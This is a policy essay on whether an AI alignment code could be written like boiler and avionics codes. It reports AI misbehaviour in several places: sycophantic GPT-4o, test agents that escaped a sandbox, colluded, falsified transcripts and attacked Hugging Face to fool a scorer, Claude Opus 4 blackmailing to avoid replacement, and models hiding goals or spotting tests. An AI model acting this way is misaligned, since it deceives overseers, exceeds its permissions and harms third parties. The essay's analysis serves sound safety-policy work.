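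DO-178C's drafters never wrote that explanation down. In 2012 Michael Holloway of NASA began to reconstruct it as an assurance case, a written argument that connects the evidence about a system to a claim about its safety. The FAA helped to fund the project. *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* started with basic questions, including the standard's assumptions and its claims for test coverage. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) extended the work to the use of assurance cases for digital systems. By then regulators had been accepting the standard for more than 35 years.

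Writing out the safety argument would make gaps easier to find but would not guarantee that the argument is sound. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case, the written argument that it was safe, was worthless. A standard at least reflects the experience of many companies, which a single team's argument may lack.

Rushby found that, in the incident reports he knew of, essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming mistakes. DO-178B seemed to be good at getting programmers to build what the requirements described. Its weak point was the earlier step, where engineers turn the needs of an aircraft into software requirements.

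### The 737 MAX

Seven years later, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after its software followed bad requirements. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted farther forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to lift the nose in some maneuvers. Boeing countered this with a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

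The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the reading stayed high after the pilots had corrected the tail, MCAS pushed the nose down again. On October 29, 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading, killing 157.

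Investigators did not blame a coding error in MCAS. The program did what its requirements specified. A tester could have fed it a high reading from one sensor and watched the tail move, and the test would have passed. (A separate display program did depart from the requirements. It was supposed to warn all crews when the two sensors disagreed, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator.)

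The mistake began in the hazard assessment. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major," two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. It did not test that assumption in a simulator with all the warnings that a failed sensor would set off. Under this rating, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not seem to apply, so one sensor appeared to be enough.

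Boeing also made MCAS stronger during development, raising the limit on each movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Several FAA officials who needed to know about this change were unaware of it. The FAA had delegated approval of the relevant safety assessment to a unit within Boeing. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked.

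After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

Defenders of DO-178C can fairly argue that it did its job, because it only covers turning requirements into correct code, and other guidelines cover the hazard assessment. But its levels depend entirely on that assessment, so if engineers underestimate a danger, they will apply too little scrutiny. Even by meeting every Level A objective, Boeing's programmers would not have learned that they needed a second sensor.

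A safeguard that Rushby had discussed in 2011 might have helped. A simple, separate monitor can check whether the aircraft is safe, rather than whether a program meets its requirements, and signal other systems to ignore a program that endangers it. Boeing eventually changed MCAS itself, which now compares both sensors, normally acts only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots' controls.

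In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA can no longer delegate findings on critical design features of airliners until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must approve the employees who act for it inside the largest companies. The law also prohibits managers from interfering with those employees.

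Congress left DO-178C unchanged. It also kept delegation, because the FAA could not have replaced thousands of company engineers. In February 2024, an expert panel that the act created reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit to protect the members' independence, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against them.

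## Whether AI failures are visible and traceable enough to write rules from

Investigators could trace the 737 MAX crashes to an untested assumption about pilots, and Congress could write a rule about such assumptions. Much of the boiler and building codes also grew out of legible failures, meaning failures that people can see, count and trace to a cause. The prospects for an alignment mandate therefore depend partly on whether AI failures are legible too.

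### Five parts of legibility

To write a rule from a failure, people usually need to notice it, trace it to the product responsible, compare the number of similar failures with a known total, reconstruct what happened and reproduce the failure by experiment.

Boilers did fairly well on all five. An explosion was hard to miss, and the wreckage showed whose boiler it was. Torn plates preserved cracks that predated the explosion. The Franklin Institute deliberately burst boilers in a quarry to study why they failed. Counts were the least reliable, since estimates of the number of boilers in Britain in 1870 differed by a factor of two. Explanations also took a long time. Steamboat boiler explosions had killed people for years before the Institute showed why boilers burst, and British juries were still calling explosions accidental decades later.

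### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The release began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the defect could spread much faster than a bad boiler design. But OpenAI could also withdraw it from every user in about a day, while lap-seam boilers stayed in service for decades.

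OpenAI traced the behavior to the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory and how recent its data was, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

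This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. To separate the effects of the three changes it named, someone would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and measure how much each flattered people. OpenAI did not describe such an experiment, and outsiders could not run it without the company's training data and reward signals.

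OpenAI had no release test for flattery. The model did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly off," but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The company promised to test for flattery and to let behavior problems block future releases. These are sensible rules drawn from a failure, but OpenAI made them for itself and can drop them.

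### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to the test. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after the threat was over.

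OpenAI first suggested that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been sharing messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

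The investigators also found that impossible tasks were a contributing cause, which a rule could address. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents given these tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, found one another and had enough time to organize. A developer could remove such tasks or give agents a way to report them. But the impossible tasks explain only what provoked the agents. The investigation did not cover why training had produced models that would attack another company to pass a test.

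OpenAI controlled almost everything the investigators needed. It set the dates they could examine, excluded its own safeguards and response from the investigation, and could redact non-public information. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. Agents had falsified small parts of at least 7 percent of the transcripts. There was far too much to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

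Before the investigators' report came out, METR published a post describing what a fuller inquiry would involve. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause. That could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the company.

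The break-in has so far led to investigations, proposals and a lawsuit, but no rule about how developers must train or contain their models. OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a safety law the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. A court order would bind only OpenAI, although other developers would probably study it.

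| | Boilers around 1900 | GPT-4o, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | At once | Within three days | First by the victim |
| Attributed | Yes, from the wreck | Yes, by OpenAI | Yes, once OpenAI came forward |
| Counted against a total | Roughly | No | No |
| Reconstructed | Often, from the metal | Partly, by OpenAI | Mostly, except for the role of training |
| Reproduced | Yes | No published experiment | No published experiment |

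Unlike a boiler, which leaves only metal behind, an AI system can leave written evidence of why it acted, an advantage the table does not show. The July agents left tens of thousands of messages and a record of their reasoning. Investigators could read an agent's own stated reasons for joining the attack, though these may be incomplete or untrue.

### A count without a total

There seems to be no AI equivalent of Fressoz's figure of 4.9 explosions a year per 10,000 British boilers. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The count of 80 could serve as a rough numerator, but the total number of test runs is not public. The rate would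 be 8 per 10,000 if there were 100,000 runs and 0.08 per 10,000 if there were 10 million.

It is also unclear what counts as one failure. The Hugging Face break-in could be one failure or, if each attacking agent is counted separately, 700. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the second count would give a failure rate of up to a few percent. But the agents recruited one another, which made the attack more like a fire spreading between houses than hundreds of independent boiler explosions. Of 533 agents active on their shared message board during the main period of the attack, more than 90 percent joined in.

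Dividing failures by total use can even reverse the trend. Steamboat explosions multiplied as river traffic grew, while the risk per mile fell. AI use is also growing quickly, so reports of misbehavior could multiply while the rate per task falls, and nobody could tell without a measure of use.

Even the known incidents are an unreliable sample. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents after OpenAI did. It also notes that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the earlier hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Developers that have disclosed no incidents may have safer models, poorer monitoring or less willingness to talk.

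### What developers must report

Reporting laws could supply some of the missing numbers, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was partly meant to do so. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, because legislating too early could entrench bad rules and waiting too long could leave people unprotected.

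| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | State government | European AI Office |
| Public access | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Confidential |

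The California report can contain little more than the date and nature of the incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Officials may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The public gets an anonymized summary each year, with the first due by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes similar confidentiality in New York.

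The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California, New York and Illinois use the same four-category definition, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three categories require actual harm, ranging from one bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

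The July break-in injured nobody, and it was debatable whether it met every part of the fourth category. California officials decided that it "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reports. In this respect the law resembles British practice before 1882, when a boiler explosion led to an official inquiry only if someone had died. The first yearly summary could therefore show few incidents or none, and readers would learn little from it about how often models misbehave.

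Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition requires a company to know, before it reports, whether a model meant to deceive anyone or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. Finding that out often takes an investigation. They would require companies to report unexpected behavior, dangerous capabilities and security failures, including those in unreleased models, even when nobody is hurt.

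The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, much as following DO-178C is a way to show compliance with aviation rules. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. Their reports should explain the chain of events and, as far as they know it, the root cause. OpenAI told the European AI Office about the July events, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It may not have had to, since it is less clear how far the duty extends to models still in testing.

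None of the three American state laws requires anyone to investigate an incident. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that they also do not specify what evidence a company must keep afterward. Investigators of a boiler explosion could usually find the boiler's plates in the rubble, but an AI company can delete transcripts and overwrite a model.

### A failure with no second chance

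Better reporting would not help if the worst failures gave no warning. A model with a harmful aim might understand that people would retrain it if they found out. It would then behave well until it could act without being stopped, and its record would look like that of a safe model. If its first visible failure were severe enough, nobody would be able to revise the rules afterward. Boiler codes, by contrast, were written after decades of trial and error and thousands of explosions.

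Some arithmetic shows what this argument depends on. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim. Suppose the model then completes a million tasks with no sign of trouble, and that a safe model would always produce such a record.

- If a model with a hidden aim would never slip, the clean record is no evidence at all, and the chance remains 5 percent.
- If it would slip once in 100,000 tasks and people would notice every slip, the chance of a clean record is e^(-10), or about 1 in 22,000. The chance that the model has a hidden aim falls to roughly 1 in 400,000.
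- If people would notice only one slip in ten, the chance of a clean record is e^(-1), or about 37 percent. The chance of a hidden aim falls only to about 2 percent.

The argument is therefore strongest for a model that hides almost perfectly, and better monitoring weakens it for any other model. The calculation also assumes that the model slips at a steady rate. This doesn't hold for a model that waits for a particular opportunity, so even a long record of good behavior may be poor evidence of what it would do then.

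Near misses are one source of evidence before a catastrophe. Boiler insurers learned from the corrosion they found as well as from explosions, and the July break-in, which killed no one, showed what agents would do. The agents hardly hid their intentions. They discussed the attack in their recorded reasoning and aimed most of their concealment at the automatic scorer. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

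AI failures may not stay this visible. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about a proposed federal reporting law, describes today's misaligned models as "loud" and argues that reports are especially valuable while that remains true. If the number of reports later falls, outsiders won't be able to tell whether models have become safer or better at hiding. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the July investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get."

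Researchers can also study misalignment without waiting for a disaster by deliberately building a misaligned model, as the Franklin Institute built boilers to burst them. In a 2024 experiment called *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. But the researchers had planted the flaw themselves, and one that arises by accident in ordinary training might be easier or harder to remove.

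Some rules have also come before local disasters. France regulated high-pressure boilers in 1823 before it had suffered an explosion, and RTCA published DO-178 before any known airliner crash due to software. Neither case fully answers the objection, because the French had read about explosions in Britain and the United States, and both sets of rules went through several revisions. The two cases show that a government or industry can act early, but getting the first rule right is harder.

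The objection is at least as damaging to a policy of waiting for more evidence. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) points out that nobody can have statistics on a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. A legislature that waited for the equivalent of thousands of boiler explosions would be relying on the first few being survivable. Legislators would still have to choose a rule, though, and failures that nobody has seen offer little guidance on which one.

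### When small failures become normal

Frequent warnings can also become easier to dismiss. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from research on the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before the launch on January 28, 1986, the booster manufacturer's engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. They now had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

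Barkett and colleagues see the same pressures in AI companies. Competition rewards speed, each uneventful release makes the next easier to approve, and safety staff may lack the power to stop a release. The events before the July attack fit this account. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorized message boards during training from May, and testing continued. The company reacted more strongly after the attack, saying in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems.

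The comparison is limited because Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX for how well investigators had documented them. They acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often this kind of drift ends in disaster. Many organizations tolerate small faults for years and fix them before they cause one. Hartford's inspectors found thousands of cases of sediment and loose scale every year, but each report went to someone who could recommend a repair and price the risk.

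Barkett and colleagues suggest a reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation, which lets pilots and others report mistakes confidentially and largely without fear of punishment. AI companies now face nearly the opposite incentive. OpenAI disclosed the July break-in although state officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report, and four months later California sued it over the incident. A competitor might decide that it is safer not to disclose. But California's complaint is partly that OpenAI disclosed too little, so a no-fault system would still need to penalize companies that leave out information.

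## Whether an alignment code has a method to require and a body to write it

When ASME's committee began work in 1911, it already had a test that steel mills ran and a formula for converting the result into a safe pressure. A committee starting on an alignment code in 2026 would also have methods to choose from, because AI developers already train models to behave well and test whether they do. It would know much less about how well those methods work outside the tests.

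### Three methods in use

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a written account of how they should behave. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes the original method. A model answered about 183,000 prompts, most of them meant to provoke harmful replies, then criticized its answers against 16 principles and rewrote them. The researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and the researchers trained it further by rewarding the kind it preferred. People who compared the results judged the new model less harmful than an equally helpful model trained on human ratings of harm.

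In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer document that explains the reasons behind them. Under the new constitution, Claude should put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgment for now, because a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values despite its training.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4, which had undergone an earlier form of constitutional training, control of the email at a fictional company. The model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, it tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and has since changed the constitution. But Opus 4 would have met the requirements of a law in early 2025 that only required developers to train their models on a written constitution.

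OpenAI uses a method called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of a safety specification and reasons about it before answering. OpenAI first shows the model the specification and collects examples of the model reasoning well about it. It then trains the model on those examples with the specification removed, so that the model has to recall the rules. Further training rewards answers that follow the rules.

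In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used this method to train two models against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or sabotaging a task. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training examples, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in the smaller o4-mini. The researchers still found some serious failures, and they showed that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

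The third candidate is a test for hidden goals. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high ratings from the automatic scorers used in training, including by exploiting their known errors, and to hide this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found it, and the fourth, which had neither, did not. Anthropic later had AI agents investigate the same model. A single agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent.

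When such a search finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden goal. If the model had a 5 percent chance of having one, and the search finds 42 percent of hidden goals and raises no false alarms, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 3 percent. Marks and colleagues also planted the goal themselves, so their result has the same limitation as the one in *Sleeper Agents*.

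### How this compares with boiler plate

ASME's formula gave designers a boiler's bursting pressure from the measured strength of its plate. Doubling the thickness of the plate doubled the answer.

No such formula exists for alignment. Researchers measured the 0.4 percent rate in situations they chose because they might tempt a model to misbehave, so it does not mean four covert actions in every 1,000 ordinary jobs. The real rate could be far lower, or higher in some situation nobody tested. Nobody can say how much safer a model would become if its developer doubled the amount of this training.

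ASME's committee did not understand everything about boilers either, which is partly why it required a factor of safety. But it knew that thicker plate of the same steel would make a boiler stronger. Developers cannot be as sure that more alignment training makes a model safer, because the training might teach it to behave well or only to recognize when it is being tested.

### Two ways to write the rule

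A prescriptive clause might require developers to train every model to recall and apply a written specification that prohibits covert actions. An inspector could check this fairly easily by asking for the specification and the training records. But a company could satisfy the clause with a vague specification and very little training. The committee would have to decide how much is enough, and nobody has the measurements it would need to do so.

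The body writing the code might also choose the wrong method. In early 2023, the obvious choice would have been training on human ratings of a model's answers, which was then the standard way to make chatbots helpful and polite. Two years later, OpenAI concluded that users' ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Deliberative alignment needs models that reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI did not release its first such model until September 2024. A company bound by the 2023 rule could have added deliberative alignment but would have had to keep the old method too.

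A performance clause would avoid naming a method, but it needs a test. For example, a model could fail if it tampered with the tests in ten or more of 1,000 repair jobs. If the jobs provoked misbehavior at the rates OpenAI and Apollo measured, o3 would tamper about 130 times before the extra training and fail. After the training, it would tamper about four times and pass the 1,000-job trial in 99 of 100 attempts.

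Legislators could demand much more. A tester would need to run about 300,000 jobs without any tampering to show with 95 percent confidence that a model tampers in fewer than one job in 100,000, by the same reasoning that gave three billion hours for flight software. At a dollar a job, that would cost $300,000, which any leading developer could afford, so the number of runs is a much smaller obstacle for AI than it was for aircraft. It would be harder to write 300,000 realistic and varied jobs, and to keep them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

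A third possibility is to impose a general duty and let a regulator recognize methods that satisfy it, as the FAA does with DO-178C. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a duty would not become obsolete when a better training method appeared. But unless someone published an accepted way to meet it, a company would learn whether it had done enough only when a regulator or court decided.

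American courts may already be able to enforce a duty of this kind. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards carry some legal force because judges in negligence cases ask what was reasonable, which can go beyond usual practice. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court held the owner liable because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. A court could similarly use a published alignment standard to help decide what was reasonable. The tug owner's fault was easy to prove, though, because a radio would have picked up the storm warnings. In an alignment case, the plaintiff would have to show that a particular training method would have prevented the harm, and could sue only after someone had been harmed.

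### How long a rule would last

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The average gap was 86 days. At that pace, a developer would release many models before a code committee finished one revision:

| Interval | Length | New models at one every 86 days |
|---|---|---|
| ASME boiler code, between editions | 2 years | about 8 |
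| ICC building codes, between editions | 3 years | about 13 |
| DO-178B to DO-178C | 19 years | about 80 |

This comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Boilermakers also released new boilers between editions of the code, and most of those boilers needed no new rules. A code has to change when the technology makes its requirements ineffective or unnecessary, and many new AI models come from much the same training process as their predecessors. ASME's "code cases," which let its committees approve an alternative between editions, would suit a field where a better method may appear at any time.

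Approving an alternative still takes evidence, and evidence about alignment goes out of date quickly. The 0.4 percent figure describes a version of o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. A more capable model might be better at learning the specification or at getting around it, so researchers would have to repeat the measurement. Boiler engineers, by contrast, could test the strength of one sample of steel and apply the result to every boiler made from the same kind of steel, for as long as mills kept making it.

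### The bodies that exist

Several organizations write standards or guidance for AI, but none has written an alignment code.

The European Union has come closest to setting up a system like ASME's. Its AI Act lets companies show compliance by following official standards, and in 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed its April 2025 deadline, and the first of the main drafts, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip some of their usual steps. In November the Commission proposed postponing the part of the law that depended on the standards.

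ASME also needed about three years to write its first code, so JTC 21 is not unusually slow for a standards committee. The larger difficulty is that the Commission asked it for standards on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The requested standards cover topics like data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, but not how to train a general-purpose model so that it does not deceive its developer.

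The international committee ISO/IEC SC 42 has worked on AI since 2017 and is best known for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization should manage AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. A company can follow all of it and still release a misaligned model. The committee comes closest to alignment in a 2024 specification on controllability, which covers how people can take control of an automated system and hand it back, but not how to train a model that will let them do so.

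The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with alignment more directly. Signatories agree to consider whether a model tends to deceive people or act against human intent, and to treat loss of control as one of four major risks. The code gives examples of safeguards, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and making its reasoning easier to follow, but each company decides which to use. Independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 participants commented. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

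In the United States, the obvious candidate to write an alignment code is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Its early published work dealt mainly with security and misuse. In 2025, for example, it reported that agents built on the Chinese company DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. The comparison is useful, but it measures how easily an outsider can hijack a model, not what the model would do on its own.

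OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress assign CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. A line-by-line review in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) found that the proposal depended on measurements nobody had developed. No agreed way to measure loss of control existed, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop one later with the companies whose models it would evaluate. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline.

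Developers have their own group, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. It has published guidance on companies' safety frameworks and on testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Its members have also agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. The members probably know more about alignment than anyone else, but the forum is not a consensus body, because all of them are developers.

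A balanced committee would need people who understand how to train AI models and do not depend on the developers for work or research money. AI does not yet have a group comparable to the engineers boiler insurers could send, who had seen thousands of boilers and whose employers lost money when one exploded.

### Can competitors agree to be careful?

A committee of competing developers also has to worry about antitrust law. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

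The subscribers may find it hard to show that there was an agreement. Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, but it lets them reach similar opinions and state them in public. It also generally protects companies that ask the government to regulate their industry, even if they ask together.

A private agreement to slow down would carry much more legal risk for the companies, and a safety motive might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society that barred its engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society said price competition would lead to cheap and unsafe work. The court refused to consider this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI developers who defended an agreement to delay their next models by saying that racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

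Writing a technical standard carries less antitrust risk. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its effect on competition, and a 2004 law guarantees this treatment to standards bodies that follow rules of openness and balance. The law also limits the damages these bodies can owe if they notify the government of their work in advance, but it doesn't cover the companies on the committee. ASME's defeat in the Hydrolevel case shows that even a respected body can be liable if its members use a standard against a competitor.

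An alignment test could raise the same suspicion. If the largest developers wrote one that cost $50 million to run, smaller competitors could reasonably ask whether safety was its only purpose. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for a committee that wrote and published tests, but it would not be enough for one that wanted to decide how fast its members should develop AI.

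### What the laws and bills require

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and respond to incidents. New York's RAISE Act is largely similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around laws of this kind, which mostly let companies choose the commitments they are then required to keep.

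SB 53 also requires companies to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a consensus body published a good alignment standard, developers would therefore have to address it without any change to the law, though they could do so by explaining why they don't follow it.

Three federal bills were under discussion in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

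Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act leaves the most to the companies. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July 2026 version, which she later revised. Developers would write their own frameworks, subject to minimum requirements that a new official would issue within 180 days. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed private verifier. The verifier would judge whether a company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

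Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that. The question is nearly as open as the one Congress gave steamboat inspectors in 1838, whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use." Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom promotes independent verification, defends this openness in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argues that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules, so a competitive market of accountable verifiers will work better. Competition might produce better tests, but it might also reward the verifier who is easiest to satisfy, as happened in Turkey when builders could choose the firms that inspected their work. A LessWrong post about the July version raises a more practical doubt in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

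Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and private organizations would again do the testing. The government already reviews some models before release under a voluntary program. Five senators complained that the program's standards for judging a model's risk were opaque (Kirsten Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A licensing law would make that review compulsory, but someone would still have to write what a model must do to pass.

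The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Because the government would impose these limits, companies would not need to agree on them among themselves. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes." Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, enough time for about six new models at the pace above.

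Neither state law names an alignment technique, and neither do the published accounts of the three federal bills. Campaigners have not asked for one either. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits, but their letter does not suggest what the standards should contain. The omission is probably wise, given how little anyone could justify putting in a statute, but it means that all of these proposals depend on standards nobody has written.

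### Too vague or too early?

Lindsey's law-review note, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, argues that leaving the details for later is an old mistake. Its main example is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess their risks and be able to shut them down completely, but it left important technical questions to a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models. Lindsey likens this to the 1838 steamboat act, which let each inspector decide for himself what counted as safe, and contrasts it with the detailed 1852 act, which worked better.

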